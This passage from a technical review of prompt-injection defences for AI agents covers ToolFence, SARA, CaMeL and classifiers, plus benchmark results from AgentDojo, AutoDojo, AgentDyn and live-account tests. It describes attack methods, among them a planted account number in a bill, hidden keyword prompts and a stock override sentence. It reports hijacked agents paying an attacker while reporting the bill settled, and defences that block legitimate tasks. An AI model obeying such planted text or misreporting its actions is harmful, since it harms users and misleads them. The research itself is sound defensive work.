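Two other designs from 2025 allow for such changes. Progent controls the agent's access to tools with policies that it can update during the task. DRIFT starts with a plan and a set of constraints on the data, and a validator adapts them as the task unfolds. Another component isolates injected instructions from the agent's memory. The validator might let the agent log in to the supplier's website, but to do so safely it has to decide whether an instruction in the file is worth following, which CaMeL's fixed program was meant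 to avoid.

### Authorising each action

The last opportunity to stop the theft is after the model has proposed a payment and before the program makes it. ToolFence, the system that Li and colleagues developed, prepares for this at the start of the task. A language model that sees only the user's request and a trusted description of the tools writes a list of permissions. Each one specifies a tool, its effect, how many times the agent may use it, and where its arguments may come from. There are three kinds of argument:

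- A **sensitive** argument must have an exact value from the user's request or a trusted record.
- A **derived** argument must come from the output of a particular tool.
- A **free** argument can have any value, because it gives the agent no extra authority.

For the December bill, the list might permit one payment, with a recipient and amount derived from the file. When the model proposes a call, a conventional program checks it with no help from a language model. It allows the call only if this condition is true:

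StageOK ∧ ToolEffectOK ∧ BindOK ∧ (κ > 0)

The symbol ∧ means "and". The task must have reached the right stage, the tool and its effect must match the permission, each argument must come from the source specified in the permission, and the number of remaining uses, κ, must be above zero.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a user who authorises a payment of $100 to a company called BillPay. If an attacker gets the model to propose sending $100 to Mallory instead, the program blocks the payment because the recipient is wrong, even though the tool and the amount are correct. A tool's output can supply a value that an existing permission requires, but it cannot create a permission.

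The December bill is a harder case than the bill-payment example in *ToolFence* because both account numbers are in the same file. In the ToolFence example, the attacker's message comes from a different source, so checking the source exposes the false account. If the permission for the December bill requires only that the recipient come from that file, the outsider's account qualifies. The limit of one payment would prevent a second transfer, but the first could still go to the wrong account. ToolFence can require a value from a specific field, which would help with a structured record but perhaps not with a plain text file.

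ToolFence can also grant a missing permission during the task. Suppose the bill says that the amount is in a separate statement, and the agent has no permission to open it. The process is as follows:

1. The program blocks the call and records it as a proposal, including its exact arguments.
2. A separate language model reviews whether the user's request makes the step necessary.
3. If the reviewer approves, the program adds a permission limited to this task, with exact arguments and a fixed number of uses.
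4. The agent proposes the call again, and the program checks it like any other.

The file can't approve the proposal, but it can influence what the agent proposes. That makes the reviewer a likely target, since an attacker could try to make a harmful step look necessary. ToolFence also stores the general form of approved permissions, without the account numbers or amounts, so that later tasks need fewer reviews. This is partly why it is faster than CaMeL. Li and colleagues measured a running-time overhead of 1.63 times for ToolFence and 12.95 times for CaMeL.

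Other guards try to work out what caused a proposed action. AttriGuard, for example, reduces the influence of outside text, replays the step, and checks whether the model still proposes the same call. But a legitimate payment also depends on outside text, because the agent has to read the bill before paying it.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) responds to this by separating action induction from runtime authorisation. Action induction means that something the agent read led it to propose an action. Authorisation means that the agent may carry it out. The paper's system, SARA, lets the agent read the whole file and keeps three records:

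- what the user's request permits
- which actions and arguments outside text has urged
- which earlier calls SARA allowed and the agent completed

To create the second record, a separate model reads the file without access to the user's goal. It reports whether the text urges any action, not whether the text is malicious. An account number is ordinary data on its own but becomes part of a suggested action when it appears in a request to send money. Once SARA finds a suggested action, it checks that every later call with an effect outside the agent stays within the user's request, relies on properly completed steps, and has a legitimate basis for each argument.

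The record of suggested actions lasts for the whole task. Otherwise, the agent might copy the outsider's account number into a note, read the note later, and treat the number as its own finding. SARA's rules allow an argument suggested by outside text only if the user's request independently supports it, even if the argument appears again later.

This should stop the payment to the outsider, but it may also stop the payment to the supplier. If the bill only lists the supplier's account number, SARA can treat the number as data from a file the user chose. But if the bill says "please transfer $120 to this account", the number is also part of an instruction in outside text, and the user never mentioned the number. SARA might still allow the payment because the user's request included the words "December bill", but that would depend on a language model's judgement.

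Unlike ToolFence, SARA doesn't expand the user's permissions during a task. New information can fill in details, such as the name of a file, but it can't authorise a new kind of action. If SARA rejects a call, it gives the agent the reason so that the agent can try another plan. SARA doesn't cover users who tell an agent to follow whatever instructions a file contains, because those users have let the file's author decide what the agent does.

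### What these defences would do to a detection prompt

If the same agent had to fill in the forum's sign-up form, which contains a hidden request for a certain word, spotlighting would probably stop it from including the word. Hines and colleagues tested spotlighting with planted instructions to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was summarising documents, datamarking reduced its compliance from about 50% to about 3%. Repeating the user's request might have less effect, because adding a word doesn't conflict with filling in a form.

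A classifier might discard the whole page, because nearly all the detection prompts that Khodayari and colleagues found are worded like attacks. The agent then couldn't fill in the form. PromptArmor would probably delete only the hidden line, so the agent would complete the form and pass for a person. Yu and colleagues' parser would probably drop the line too, because the agent doesn't need it. Their second check might let the line through, because a request to include a word doesn't trigger a tool call. That check would be more likely to catch a honeypot that asks the agent to contact an outside address.

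Training is likely to make detection prompts much less effective. The main tests of StruQ and SecAlign counted an attack as successful if the model printed a specific word, which is close to what the forum asks for. StruQ reduced the success rate of handwritten attacks to 2% or less, and SecAlign reduced it to zero. Wallace and colleagues also trained their model to ignore some similar planted instructions, such as a request to include a link in the answer.

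This kind of training also discourages the model from reporting hidden text, because the correct response is the one it would have given without that text. The forum's owner therefore doesn't detect the agent, and the user never learns that the form contained a hidden request.

Planning and authorisation interfere much less. The user asked the agent to submit the form, so the plan or list of permissions already includes that action, and the hidden line changes only what the agent writes. CaMeL still needs a model to write the answers, and that model may follow the line. ToolFence would probably treat the answers as free arguments and leave them unchecked. SARA might reject an answer that contains the word, because once outside text has urged an action, it reviews every argument in a call with outside effects.

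With ToolFence, the forum could detect the agent, while an attacker's instruction to email a private file would fail unless the reviewer mistakenly approved it. Site owners and security engineers could both accept that result. But the forum can detect the agent only if the model follows its hidden line, so detection would probably fail if a developer added ToolFence to a model with SecAlign's training.

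## Benchmark evidence on how often agents are hijacked

How well these defences work depends heavily on the attacker. A filter can block every copy of a well-known attack but miss a reworded version. Most published hijacking rates come from benchmarks that use well-known attacks, so these rates can make an agent look much safer than it is.

### How AgentDojo builds a test

Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo from 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals across four simulated settings. They paired every task with every goal in the same setting.

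| Setting | User tasks | Attacker goals | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| **Total** | **97** | **27** | **629** |

In one banking case, the agent is asked to pay a December bill, while the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark places the attacker's text in something the agent must read to do the task. The agent then calls its tools as usual, and those calls change the simulated accounts.

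When the agent stops, two short programs inspect the accounts. One checks whether the agent paid the bill, and the other checks whether money went to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the judge because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

An attack that only partly works counts as a failure. One travel goal requires the agent to both book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal information. GPT-4o often did one of these but never both, so the attack success rate for that goal was 0%.

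The benchmark has since grown to over 900 cases, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026). Results from different years therefore don't always cover the same cases.

### The first results, and why the template wore out

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) was an earlier, simpler test. It combined 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. Each case gave the agent a prepared tool result containing the attacker's instruction and recorded what the agent did next. A GPT-4 agent whose tools were described in its prompt obeyed the attacker 24% of the time. Adding a stock sentence that told the agent to ignore earlier instructions raised that to 47%. A version of GPT-4 trained to call tools obeyed only about 7% of the time, with or without the added sentence.

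In AgentDojo's first tests, the strongest template hijacked GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases. Companies have since replaced all these models, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. But AgentDojo and InjecAgent both showed that an attack's success depends heavily on its wording. Getting one name wrong in the AgentDojo template cut its success rate to about 23%. The stock sentence that doubled InjecAgent's success rate against GPT-4 reduced it from 11% to 3% against Claude 2.

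Developers have kept testing new models and defences against AgentDojo's attack template. The text is public, so a company can train a model on it or on something similar, and a classifier can learn its distinctive phrases. After that, a low hijacking rate shows only that the system recognises this attack, and is little evidence that it would resist a new one.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared the template with an adaptive attack. With no added defence, the template never hijacked GPT-5 Mini, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of cases. The template's failure is what we would expect if OpenAI had trained the model on it, but doesn't prove that OpenAI did.

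### Twelve defences against a persistent attacker

Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get harmful output. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

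To test agents, they chose 80 AgentDojo cases and gave an automated attacker up to 800 attempts at each. They counted a case as broken if any attempt worked, whereas the 2024 benchmarks gave the attacker only one attempt. The table compares this attacker with the fixed template.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
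| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| ProtectAI's detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Model Armor is a commercial filter from Google. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and treats any tool call that appears in both runs as a sign of injection. PIGuard did best with Gemini, but the agent it protected completed only 39% of ordinary user tasks, compared with 74% without a defence.

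With no defence, the attacker made a median of 13 attempts before its first success against Gemini and 58 against GPT-5 Mini, excluding cases where it never succeeded.

Training against known attacks did no better. The fixed template succeeded against the Meta-SecAlign model in 5% of cases, and the adaptive attack succeeded in 96%. StruQ failed every time the attacker tried to make the model print a specific word. A site owner who tried enough wordings could probably get a detection prompt past this kind of training too.

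More than 500 people also attacked agents in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that allowed a comparison with the automated attacker, which succeeded in 69% of them.

These results are close to the worst case, because the automated attacker could see a filter's confidence score and contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Someone who plants an instruction on a web page normally gets much less feedback. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should withstand an attacker who knows how it works, which is the usual standard in computer security.

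The study also left out planning defences such as CaMeL, because they would certainly have stopped the attack in most of the chosen cases.

### An attacker with less information

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a more ordinary attacker. It doesn't know which defence the agent has or what the user asked for, and it learns only how often each version of its text worked. It has six rounds to improve the text, which then has to work for every user task that involves reading the same content.

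They tested this attacker against ten defences and five main models, using three of AgentDojo's four settings and three settings from another benchmark. These are the AgentDojo results for GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | User tasks completed, no attack | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder not to obey tool results | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
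| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| Prompt Guard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI's detector | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

DataFilter is a language model trained to delete injected instructions. ROPE blocks a tool call if a sensitive value in it came from untrusted content instead of the user. ROPE and AutoDojo share several authors.

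In some rows the adaptive attack succeeds less often than the fixed one, because Ma and colleagues made the attacker write a new attack each time, even where the fixed template worked better. A real attacker could use either, so the higher success rate is the better guide to the risk.

The four defences that restrict the agent's actions resisted attacks much better than those that look for suspicious text. CaMeL stopped every attack on GPT-4o-mini, but its agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as an undefended one. Progent and ROPE lowered the completion rate on these tasks by only a few points.

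The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of defence. Without any defence, 0.3% of fixed attacks and 1.8% of adaptive ones succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, so almost any defence tested only on that model would look excellent.

More rounds helped the attacker only a little. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, its success rate was 26.0% after two rounds and 30.8% after twelve. Showing the attacker PIGuard's internal scores and why its attempts failed reduced the rate from 28.0% to 23.4%. The attacker learned to write text that passed the filter but influenced the agent less effectively.

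### Tasks that leave the choice to the content

Ma and colleagues also sorted the user tasks by how much the agent had to rely on outside content to decide what to do. The table shows attack success rates for GPT-4o-mini.

| What the request leaves open | Example | No defence, fixed attack | PIGuard, adaptive attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Change my address to the one given here | 43.3% | 17.3% | 3.1% |
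| The details | Pay the bill in this file | 63.9% | 31.1% | 10.1% |
| The action itself | Do everything on the to-do list at this web address | 87.5% | 54.2% | 8.3% |

When the user leaves the action open, the attacker's text can look like another item on the list rather than an instruction to an AI. Ma and colleagues examined one such attack in the December bill task, where the user doesn't specify the payee or amount. PIGuard removed most of the fixed attack, and no payment went to the attacker. The adaptive version looked like an ordinary bill with a different account number, so PIGuard let it through. The agent paid the attacker and reported that it had settled the bill.

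A filter has little to detect in such a bill, but if the user names the payee, the agent or a program checking its actions can compare the bill with that name. Neither can make this comparison when the user just asks the agent to do everything on a list. People often delegate this way because spelling out each step would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

The evidence for the last row is thin, with only four user tasks and 24 attack cases, of which 13 succeeded (54.2%). The rows also differ in setting. Of the 17 tasks that left nothing open, 13 were in travel, where attacks on GPT-4o-mini usually worked least often. But the pattern also appears within banking, the only setting with all three kinds of task. There, adaptive attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 13.9%, 23.2% and 66.7% of the time.

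In one setting from AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, however, the three kinds of task were about equally vulnerable. Progent's advantage also varied by model. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Progent let through five of the 24 attacks on tasks that left the action open.

### Tests on working accounts

AgentDojo's bank and inbox are simulations. For *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) installed OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, on a real server. They gave it test accounts for email and three chat services, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. They ran 169 attacks on each of five models, with goals such as forwarding private email, turning off the firewall and transferring cryptocurrency.

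| Model | Group chat (15) | Code repositories (4) | Email (50) | Local files (50) | Web tutorial (50) | All (169) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 50% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 100% | 6% | 12% | 0% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 100% | 20% | 34% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 100% | 6% | 50% | 0% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 12% | 30% | 20% | 29.6% |

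The group-chat attacks worked every time because OpenClaw gave every message in the group the role of user, even if the writer had never paired an account with the agent. A model trained to put its user first would then tend to obey a stranger. Without those 15 cases, the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 10.7% to 1.9%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's falls only to 22.7%. So most of Claude's failures, but not most of Gemini's, came from the software around the model.

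Zhao and colleagues then added a filter and a program that checked each tool call before it ran. With GPT-5.3-Codex, this defense stopped every attack. In a set of ordinary tasks, it blocked or sent for human review only 9 of 899 tool calls. But the researchers had tailored the rules to the benchmark's attacks and did not test attackers who adapted to the rules.

In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) studied one kind of mistake in more depth. An agent works in a browser where the user is signed in to an online service. In one scenario, the user asks only for a summary of a page, and a short note on the page presents approving another program's access to the account as part of the work. In the other, the user asks the agent to finish any pending setup, and the page supplies an outside address to receive the account's billing data.

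The agent completed the unauthorised action in all 73 runs without a defence (55 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 18 with GPT-5.5). No agent attempted the action in the 92 runs where the page contained a harmless note instead.

In AutoDojo, fewer than 2% of attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded. AutoDojo and Hossen's test used different agent software and different goals, and Hossen's main experiment used only one direct note per scenario. On another version of the pages, a less direct note in small print worked in 4 of 10 runs with the same model. A low attack success rate on one benchmark therefore doesn't show that a model is safe in general.

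Attacks still succeeded 7 times out of 10 when the model was told that only the user's request could authorise access. With the same instruction, only 1 in 10 succeeded on pages whose code labelled the note as untrusted. Testing only on those pages would have made the instruction seem more effective than it was.

Hossen then moved the check to the online service. Before the agent starts, the service receives a list of what the user's request authorises, and it rejects anything else. The agents still tried the unauthorised action in all 70 attack runs, and the service blocked it every time. The service allowed the action in all 73 runs in which the user had named it.

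If the user asks the agent to complete whatever setup a page describes, the check refuses even a legitimate address, because the user never named it. The check also works only if the service knows that an agent is acting and gets the list through a channel that web pages can't alter. In 49 of the 53 blocked runs involving account access, the agent's final answer still listed approving the request as a next step, and a user who followed that advice would give the attacker access anyway.

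### Turning down attention to untrusted text

Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, changed how the model reads. A language model contains many attention heads, each of which decides how much weight to give to each earlier token. The researchers label every token as trusted, untrusted or part of the formatting, and give each head a small set of learned gates. With s as the head's usual score for a token and g as the learned value for that kind of token, the weight before normalisation becomes:

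exp(s) × σ(g)

The sigmoid σ(g) lies between 0 and 1. If a head gives equal weight to the user's request and a planted instruction, gates of about 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text change the shares to 91% and 9%. Other heads can still attend strongly to the untrusted text, so the model can summarise a page without following its instructions. For Llama 3.3 70B, training adjusts only 46,080 numbers.

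The researchers trained attacker models against several targets and tested the attackers on InjecAgent goals they hadn't seen. The table shows the best result any attacker achieved.

| Model | No added defence | Meta-SecAlign training | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

This is a large improvement under adaptive attack, but the low rates may partly reflect weak attackers. The attacker trained directly against the gates succeeded so rarely during training that it had little to learn from. A different attack, which uses the model's internal workings, still succeeded in half of the test cases, though it needed about three times as much computation as it did without the gates.

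The gates also lowered Llama's completion rate on AgentDyn's clean tasks from 34% to 18%, and they made GPT-OSS-20B worse at noticing attacks. When asked to summarise emails and flag any injected instructions, GPT-OSS-20B flagged 11% without the gates and 3% with them.

However, the gates on some heads increased attention to untrusted text. When the researchers left only those gates on, the model flagged 28% of the injections and obeyed 0.3%. A model may therefore be able to both notice hidden instructions and resist them. This test is weak evidence about resistance, though, because even the unmodified model obeyed less than 1% of the time.

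### Company figures and the meaning of 1%

AI companies run similar tests before releasing their models. Zhao and colleagues note that Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes results on Agent Red Teaming, a private benchmark that came out of a public contest with 1.8 million submissions. The card also covers adaptive attacks on agents that write code, browse the web and operate a computer. According to Hossen, companies offering browser agents report that some attacks still succeed with the companies' defences on.

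The hijacking rate a company reports is hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used, how many attempts the attacker had, and which safeguards were on. In an outside test, Shilov and colleagues found that InjecAgent's fixed attacks never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, while an attacker trained against that model succeeded 36% of the time.

Even a low rate per attempt can be a serious problem when attempts are cheap. If each attempt has an independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is:

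1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Attempts | 1% chance each | 0.1% chance each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt needs 69 attempts for even odds of succeeding at least once. Sending 69 emails costs almost nothing. The attacker can also plant one line where many agents will read it. If 10,000 agents read it and 1% obey, the attacker hijacks 100.

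The contest that Nasr and colleagues ran had similar results. In the scenarios they list for GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded. Yet in each of the 29 scenarios they compared, at least one contestant found an attack that worked.

Real attempts are not independent, so the risk can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. Attackers who learn from each failure become more likely to succeed. But a 1% average could also mean that the attack works every time in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the others, where repeating it would achieve nothing. Companies could distinguish these cases by publishing the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds within 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

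## Benchmark evidence on legitimate instructions that defences block

An agent that ignores every instruction it finds in web pages and emails is hard to hijack, but it also can't verify an account, accept an invitation or follow a checkout process, because these tasks require following such instructions. Security benchmarks barely measured this problem until February 2026, when Li and colleagues released AgentDyn. Every task in AgentDyn includes a third-party instruction that the agent has to follow. Several defences that had done well on AgentDojo made agents fail nearly all of these tasks.

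### What earlier tests left out

An agent can plan the December bill task in full before it opens the file, and the same is true of most AgentDojo tasks. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of the benchmark's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it reads. A defence that holds the agent to its first plan therefore loses little on AgentDojo. The benchmark's files and messages also rarely contain helpful instructions, so a filter could remove every instruction it found and still score well on both security and utility.

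AgentDyn has 60 user tasks, 20 in each of three settings: shopping, managing GitHub repositories, and daily life. Li and colleagues wrote 28 attacker goals and paired each with all 20 tasks in its setting, which gives 560 attack cases. The tasks take an average of 7.1 steps across 3.2 applications, compared with 3.5 steps and 1.4 applications in AgentDojo.

The attacker's text appears only where an outsider could plausibly put it. In AgentDojo, one planted instruction is in the main text of a personal website, where it could pass for the owner's words. On a comparable AgentDyn page, the planted instruction is in an advertising banner, and the page keeps its HTML, so the agent can see that the text belongs to an advertisement. Some official messages come from real addresses, such as GitHub's no-reply address, which a model may recognise. A defence could therefore use some evidence about who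 wrote each instruction.

### A purchase that needs a one-time code

In one of the shopping scenarios, the shop asks the customer to verify their account at checkout. Suppose a user has asked the agent to order a lamp. The task then goes roughly like this:

1. The agent finds the lamp and tries to check out.
2. The shop replies that the user must verify the account first, and that it has emailed a one-time code.
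3. The agent opens the user's inbox and reads the code.
4. It gives the code to the shop and completes the order.

The user never mentioned the inbox. The agent has a reason to open it only because the shop, a third party, said to.

Several defences could fail at this point. A tool filter would probably leave out the email tools, which seem irrelevant to buying a lamp. CaMeL's fixed program would have no step for fetching a code. A classifier might mistake the shop's message for an injection and discard it, so the agent would never learn about the code.

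### Results with GPT-4o

Li and colleagues tested ten defences. The table gives their results for GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is a separate model fine-tuned from Llama 3.3 70B.

| Defence | User tasks completed, no attack | User tasks completed, under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
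| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| ProtectAI's detector | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

Each percentage in the first column, which covers runs with no attack, comes from only 60 tasks. Prompt sandwiching's ten-point lead over no defence is a difference of six tasks, which could easily be chance. With PIGuard, the number of tasks the agent completed fell from 32 to 6, a drop too large to be easily explained by chance.

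Progent and DRIFT can adapt during a task, but both still lost a lot of utility. Li and colleagues found that Progent did not reliably assign the right permissions when there were many tools. Over a long task, its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost everything useful. DRIFT kept more utility than CaMeL but still depended too heavily on its initial plan.

Prompt Guard 2 caused no apparent loss on clean content. But when the detector flags an attack, the program discards the whole tool result, so the agent loses the useful text along with the attacker's line. Someone who only wanted to stop agents from using a page could do so by planting an obvious injection there.

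Some defences have low attack success rates partly because the agents fail at their tasks. An agent that gives up at checkout may never reach the text that would have hijacked it, or may no longer have the tools to obey it.

Meta SecAlign seems to offer the best balance, but the comparison is questionable. Li and colleagues report that Llama 3.3 70B completed only 10% of the tasks without Meta SecAlign's training against injections and more than five times as many with it. Such training is unlikely to improve performance on ordinary tasks that much. Shilov and colleagues measured 34% for an unmodified Llama on the same benchmark, so something in Li and colleagues' setup may have lowered the original model's score. The 9% attack success rate was also measured with a fixed template, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks almost always succeeded against a Meta SecAlign model.

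### Newer models

A more capable model doesn't solve the problem, because the defence still withholds what the model needs. The next table shows the share of tasks that three newer models completed when nobody was attacking. (All three have since been superseded.)

| Defence | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 61.7% | 71.7% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73.3% | 58.3% | 70.0% |
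| Spotlighting | 68.3% | 56.7% | 68.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 65.0% | 55.0% | 70.0% |
| ProtectAI's detector | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| PIGuard | 18.3% | 11.7% | 13.3% |
| Tool filter | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 23.3% | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| DRIFT | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.3% |

The benchmark's standard attack rarely worked on these models even without a defence. It succeeded in 0.4% of cases with GPT-5 Mini, 0.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.0% with GPT-5.1. On these figures, some of the defences seem to block far too much useful work for the few attacks they stop. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, DRIFT reduced the number of successful attacks from five out of 560 to one, but it also reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 43 to 17.

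That comparison is less informative when the attacks are weak, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that theirs are weak against the latest models. They also wrote adaptive attacks by hand, which succeeded in 2.1% of cases with GPT-5 Mini, 3.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.6% with GPT-5.1. They conclude that research on attacks lags behind research on defences.

The evidence from AgentDojo doesn't support that conclusion. Nasr and colleagues' automated attacker succeeded in 75% of its cases against an undefended GPT-5 Mini. Results also depend on which adaptive attack is used. When Ma and colleagues gave AutoDojo and four earlier adaptive attacks the same budget, AutoDojo succeeded 52.4% of the time against an undefended agent, and the best of the others succeeded 23.1% of the time. AgentDyn is therefore much better evidence of how much defences interfere with legitimate instructions than of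 how much protection they add.

### When asking the user counts as failing

Some of the loss in performance also depends on how Li and colleagues ran the test. Agents often stopped to ask the user before taking an unexpected step, such as requesting a one-time code, and this lowered their scores. The researchers therefore added an instruction to "complete all tasks automatically without requesting user confirmation".

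This keeps the test automatic, but it removes a safeguard that many users would want. In one scenario, the bank requires a code because a payment exceeds $500. The code is supposed to show that the account holder approves, which it no longer does if the agent fetches it from the inbox. AgentDyn would count a defence that made the agent check with the user here as a failure, although it might be the better product.

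Some of the helpful instructions would also make a careful person hesitate. In one email, a friend recommends a website that gives discount coupons to people who enter their shopping account's email address. In another, a friend asks the user to buy a light bulb and includes a username and password to pay with. Both friends and scammers send such emails, but Li and colleagues know that theirs are harmless because they wrote them.

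The worst scores have a different cause. If a filter deletes the shop's message, the agent doesn't know that the shop wants a code, so it can't ask the user for it.

CaMeL's zero, by contrast, follows almost directly from how the two systems work. Every AgentDyn task requires a change of plan, which CaMeL can't make. Better security policies probably wouldn't help, since a policy can permit a step but can't add it to the program. How much this matters depends on how often real tasks need replanning. Tasks that need it make up 6% of AgentDojo and all of AgentDyn, but these shares reflect what the designers chose to test, not what users ask for.

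### Suspicious words and ordinary instructions

A simpler kind of over-defence is flagging harmless text because of particular words. Li and Liu tested detectors for this with their 339 harmless sentences, a dataset called NotInject. To find the words, they ranked every word by how common it was in a collection of attacks and again in a collection of ordinary requests. They scored each word w as follows:

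Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w)

R_b is the word's rank in the benign collection and R_m is its rank in the malicious one, where the most common word ranks first. A word that ranks 50th in attacks and 2,000th in ordinary requests scores 1,950, which makes it a likely trigger. Words listed by mistake were then removed.

Some newer guard models do well on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's error rate rose from zero to 3.5%, and Llama Guard 4's from zero to 2.7%. LLaDA-Guard, which the paper introduces, flagged none. But every sentence in NotInject is harmless, so a guard that never flagged anything would also score perfectly.

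A detector can score well and still block useful instructions. Li and Liu trained PIGuard specifically to stop reacting to single words, yet GPT-4o completed only 6 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks with PIGuard as its defence. The shop's message about the code is an instruction from a third party, so a detector that looks for such instructions would identify it correctly, but it would be wrong to block it.

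Installation guides make this problem worse because they consist largely of instructions. A user who asks an agent to install software wants it to run the commands in the project's README, the file that introduces the project and usually explains the setup. For *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 500 README files from GitHub and made a second version of each with an added instruction to leak private data. They tested detectors on the clean files, files with the attack in the text, and files with the attack behind a link.

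| Detector | Clean files flagged | Attack in the file flagged | Attack behind a link flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymize | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| BanCode | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| BanSubstrings | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| PromptInjection | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| o3 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 30% | 0% |
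| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The first four detectors are scanners from LLM Guard, a toolkit from the company ProtectAI. Eight other scanners in the toolkit detected none of the attacks. False alarms occur because the scanners match shell commands, file paths and web links, which harmless installation files normally contain too.

However, most of these scanners look for things other than prompt injection. Anonymize masks personal details such as email addresses, and BanSubstrings looks for words on a list, which in this test included "test", "hello" and "private". That helps explain why they flagged ordinary software documentation. The PromptInjection scanner is the fairest test, and it flagged clean and malicious files at the same rate, so its warnings did not help tell them apart.

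When given only a one-line request to judge whether a file was safe, GPT-4o and o3 flagged 90% of the attacks in the files themselves and none of the clean files. This is better than Kao and colleagues suggest when they conclude that neither the scanners nor the language models detect attacks reliably without too many false alarms. Both models did much worse when the attack was behind a link. If they read only the README, they could not have seen it, and a system that checked each linked page as the agent opened it might do better.

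Kao and colleagues also suggest letting agents follow only one level of links in documentation. They expect this to reduce attacks without much harm to legitimate use, but their results provide little support for this. Most of the attacks they tried worked at least as often one link away as in the README, although they ran only seven trials per combination. They also didn't measure how often genuine setup instructions are more than one link away.

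### Rules for what to leave alone

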